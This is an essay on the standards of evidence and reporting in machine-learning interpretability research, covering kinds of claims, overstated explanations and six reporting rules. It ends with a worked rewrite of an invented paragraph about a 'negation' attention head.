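In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to help evaluate models, for example by detecting when a model reaches a right answer through a flawed process. They argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. Falsifiable claims, which Leavitt and Morcos also called for, are ones that a test could show to be wrong. Reproducible claims hold up in repeated runs and on unfamiliar kinds of input, and predictive claims specify what the model will do in untested cases.

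They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. A researcher finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the researcher could describe the neuron as responding either to doctors or to men. The first description suggests a biased model, while the second suggests one that picked up the person's gender from the sentence. To choose between them, the researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, which the training data doesn't contain.

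A signal of structure wouldn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because the pattern is real under both. Olah and Jermyn accept this limit for the curve detectors: "We could argue over interpretation, but there's clearly something there".

Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two, while attention fails all three. These ratings are their own judgments, and the one for attention seems too harsh, because the same method can support both testable and untestable claims. For example, Luger and colleagues' claim about foreign cities concerned an attention head and could easily have failed.

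Lee and colleagues, like Olah and Jermyn, distrust surface scores. Two models can have the same benchmark score while one reasons soundly and the other uses shortcuts, just as Anscombe's datasets share their summary statistics. Both groups also reject a persuasive picture if something less interesting could have produced it. They differ mainly over when qualitative evidence is enough. Lee and colleagues treat falsifiability and reproducibility as the minimum before anyone acts on a claim, whereas Olah and Jermyn think some patterns are clear enough to establish a discovery.

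Strict tests can lead to discoveries too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical pass marks before the analysis and credits three of its most useful results to clear failures to meet them. One was that, late in training, a common shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects. Without a pass mark, it would have been easy to weaken the original claim and move on.

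### Four kinds of claim

An existence claim needs the least evidence. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept a commercial model whose workings are secret as proof that a system can do something at all, but not as a reliable basis for estimating how well that model will perform later. One reason is that companies change their models. For example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023.

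A single transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is enough reason for a user to warn others. A few people will waste a day trying to reproduce it if it turns out to be misleading, but other people may get hurt if the user says nothing because it is only one case. The warning should include the whole conversation, the model's version and the date, since the company may withdraw that version before anyone can check.

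When an effect is very large, you also don't need a significance test to see that the intervention worked, but the effect doesn't show that the feature was named correctly. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude in which researchers had amplified a feature they called "the Golden Gate Bridge", and the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from a graph that the name fits only the feature's strongest activations, which make up less than 10% of the total. Even if the true figure were three times as high, most of the activations would have nothing to do with the bridge.

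This error does no harm in a public demonstration. But if someone used the feature to detect mentions of the bridge and counted every activation as a mention, about nine in ten detections would be false positives.

You can often find the cause of a bug by looking at a few examples, and fixing it then tests the diagnosis. Suppose a researcher reads five transcripts in which a model fails at long sums and notices that every answer stops mid-sentence at the same length. The researcher finds a limit on answer length and raises it. Accuracy on the whole set of sums then rises from 40% to 85%. Hand-picking the five transcripts doesn't weaken this result, because the second run covered every sum.

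The second run is worth doing even when the bug is obvious. Anthropic's 2024 notes describe a bug in a method for reviving "dead" autoencoder features, which never activate. The code treated every feature as dead at the start of training, but fixing this made the training results worse. A fix that works can also mislead if it changes several things at once. Lipton and Steinhardt cite research by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements came from better tuning, not from the new network designs credited for them.

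A wrong diagnosis of a bug usually does little harm, because the failures come back. It does more harm if the fix only hides the failures, for example by dropping unfinished answers from the accuracy score.

Observation alone is not enough to support a general claim about how a model works. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, the change causes refusals on the prompts tested, but the model may normally refuse in some other way.

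An error here can be serious. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature, found in chat-style text, that did not carry over to ordinary web text. If developers relied on such a feature to block dangerous requests, an unusual prompt might get past it. Peer review doesn't settle such claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Even a correct explanation of one model may not apply to another, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses which parts of a claim we should expect to carry over.

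### Speculation presented as explanation

Readers can hold these claims to different standards only if they can tell which kind a paper is making. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalisation, a popular technique for training networks. The paper that introduced it said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly, changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training, but never specified how to measure those changes. Another paper had already repeated this explanation as "well-known" by the time later research suggested that it may be wrong.

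Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. The paper speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction, but in a section headed "Motivation", which helps readers avoid mistaking the idea for a result. They also criticise Steinhardt's own papers and recall being reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

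In interpretability papers, the choice of verb can make a measurement sound like an explanation. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence, for example when a paper reports a probe's accuracy by saying that a layer "encodes" a concept. They call the study a pilot, and the result depends on how they interpreted such verbs, since some researchers may use "encodes" to mean only that the information can be recovered with a probe.

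In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A two-person audit of 30 papers had similar results, although the counts of some problems depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, what it assumes, and how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

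Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a simpler check, in which researchers ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. If they wouldn't, the explanation belongs under a heading like "Motivation".

### Six rules for reporting

A paper should state how the researcher chose its examples, precisely enough for someone else to draw the same ones, such as "the 20 highest activations in the first million words of the corpus" rather than "representative examples". This applies to random draws too. Van der Ben and colleagues drew passages four times for one feature and got four different labels, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names or titles followed by a brief description". The simulation scores ranged from −0.125 to 0.529, so a paper that reported only the best draw would make the feature look much clearer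 than it is.

Chosen examples should appear next to a random sample, because otherwise readers see only the best cases. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers) makes this point about feature visualisations, images that show what activates a neuron in an image classifier, which often look abstract and strange when they aren't cherry-picked. Karvonen and colleagues showed a random sample of CHIVE's investigations. Ten or twenty random examples are usually enough to show whether the chosen ones are typical.

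Every count needs a denominator, because "We found 12 sentences in which the neuron responds to a noun phrase" could describe 12 sentences out of 15 or out of 15,000. The right denominator depends on the claim. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the share of its activations that concern the bridge measures how well the name fits. To find out how many mentions of the bridge the feature misses, researchers need the share of those mentions that activate it.

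Researchers should also report how many hypotheses they tried, and roughly how many neurons, heads and thresholds. Nobody will have exact numbers after free exploration, but "about 40 neurons and three ideas" is much more useful than nothing. A neuron that matches ten labels is less impressive if the researcher searched 700 neurons to find it.

The main text should include cases that don't fit the claim, with the researcher's best guess about why. These cases show where the claim stops holding, and studying them is often the quickest way for someone else to improve on it. If the researcher found none, they should report how many cases they checked and how they searched. The main text should also include rival explanations. When several fit the evidence equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

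Exploratory findings should be labeled as exploratory. Anthropic asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and it has added notes to some 2024 items saying that the team's views have changed. But a general notice at the top of a page is easily lost when someone cites a single result, so the sentence reporting the finding should also include a phrase such as "while exploring, we noticed". When a paper presents a result as a test, a preregistered plan lets readers check whether it was planned as one.

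For salience maps and related methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends also reporting the result of at least one randomisation check, a measure of stability, and the method's known failures that might apply.

Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that high standards slow research down. They note that a breakthrough paper on image recognition introduced several techniques without testing them separately, and that some later proved unnecessary. The results were so strong and the experiments so expensive that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. They offer their standards as heuristics that researchers may break if they can't share an idea otherwise. The six rules here take much less work, since most of them require only a sentence about what the researcher has already done. A bigger danger than slowing research down is that tired reviewers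 will check that each item is present without asking whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Rewriting a paragraph about one attention map

The following paragraph is invented, but its faults are common:

> Figure 3 shows how the model processes negation. In "It's not the best film of the year", head 7 in layer 5 attends strongly from "best" to "not" (0.62). The model has learned to check for a negation before it evaluates an adjective. This negation head explains why the model correctly labels the review as negative.

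The only measurement is the attention weight of 0.62. "Has learned to look for a negation" is a claim about all sentences, based on one. "Before it judges" describes an order of events that nobody measured, and "explains why" needs evidence from an intervention on the head. Once the name "negation head" is published, other researchers may repeat it as fact.

The paragraph also leaves out the search over heads. Suppose the model has 144 heads, each of which can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. At "best", there are five such tokens: "It", "'s", "not", "the" and "best". If each head put its largest weight on one of the five at random, about 144/5 ≈ 29 heads would put it on "not". Attention in real heads isn't random, and 0.62 is higher than a weight has to be to be the largest of the five, but finding one such head is not surprising.

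Without any new experiments, the researcher could write:

> While exploring the model, we looked at the attention maps of all 144 heads for one review, "It's not the best film of the year", which the model correctly labels as negative. We show head 7 in layer 5 because it had the highest attention weight from "best" to "not" (0.62). We have not looked at this head on other sentences, so we do not know whether it responds to negation or just attends to the word two places back. We also have not tested whether changing its attention affects the label.

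This version is longer and less exciting, but everything in it is true, and it gives the reader two ideas to test. A random sample would improve it further. Suppose the researcher draws 20 reviews at random from those in which "not" applies to an adjective, and finds that the adjective attends most to "not" in 12 of them. That sounds like moderate support for a negation head. But the eight reviews that don't fit point to another explanation:

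| Where "not" is | Reviews | Reviews in which "not" gets the most attention |
|---|---|---|
| Two words before the adjective | 12 | 11 |
| Anywhere else | 8 | 1 |

The head now looks more like one that attends to the word two places back, whatever that word is. The researcher noticed this pattern while exploring, so they need to test it on new sentences too. In "It's not by any measure the best film of the year", a head that responds to negation should still attend from "best" to "not", while one that responds to position should attend from "best" to "measure".
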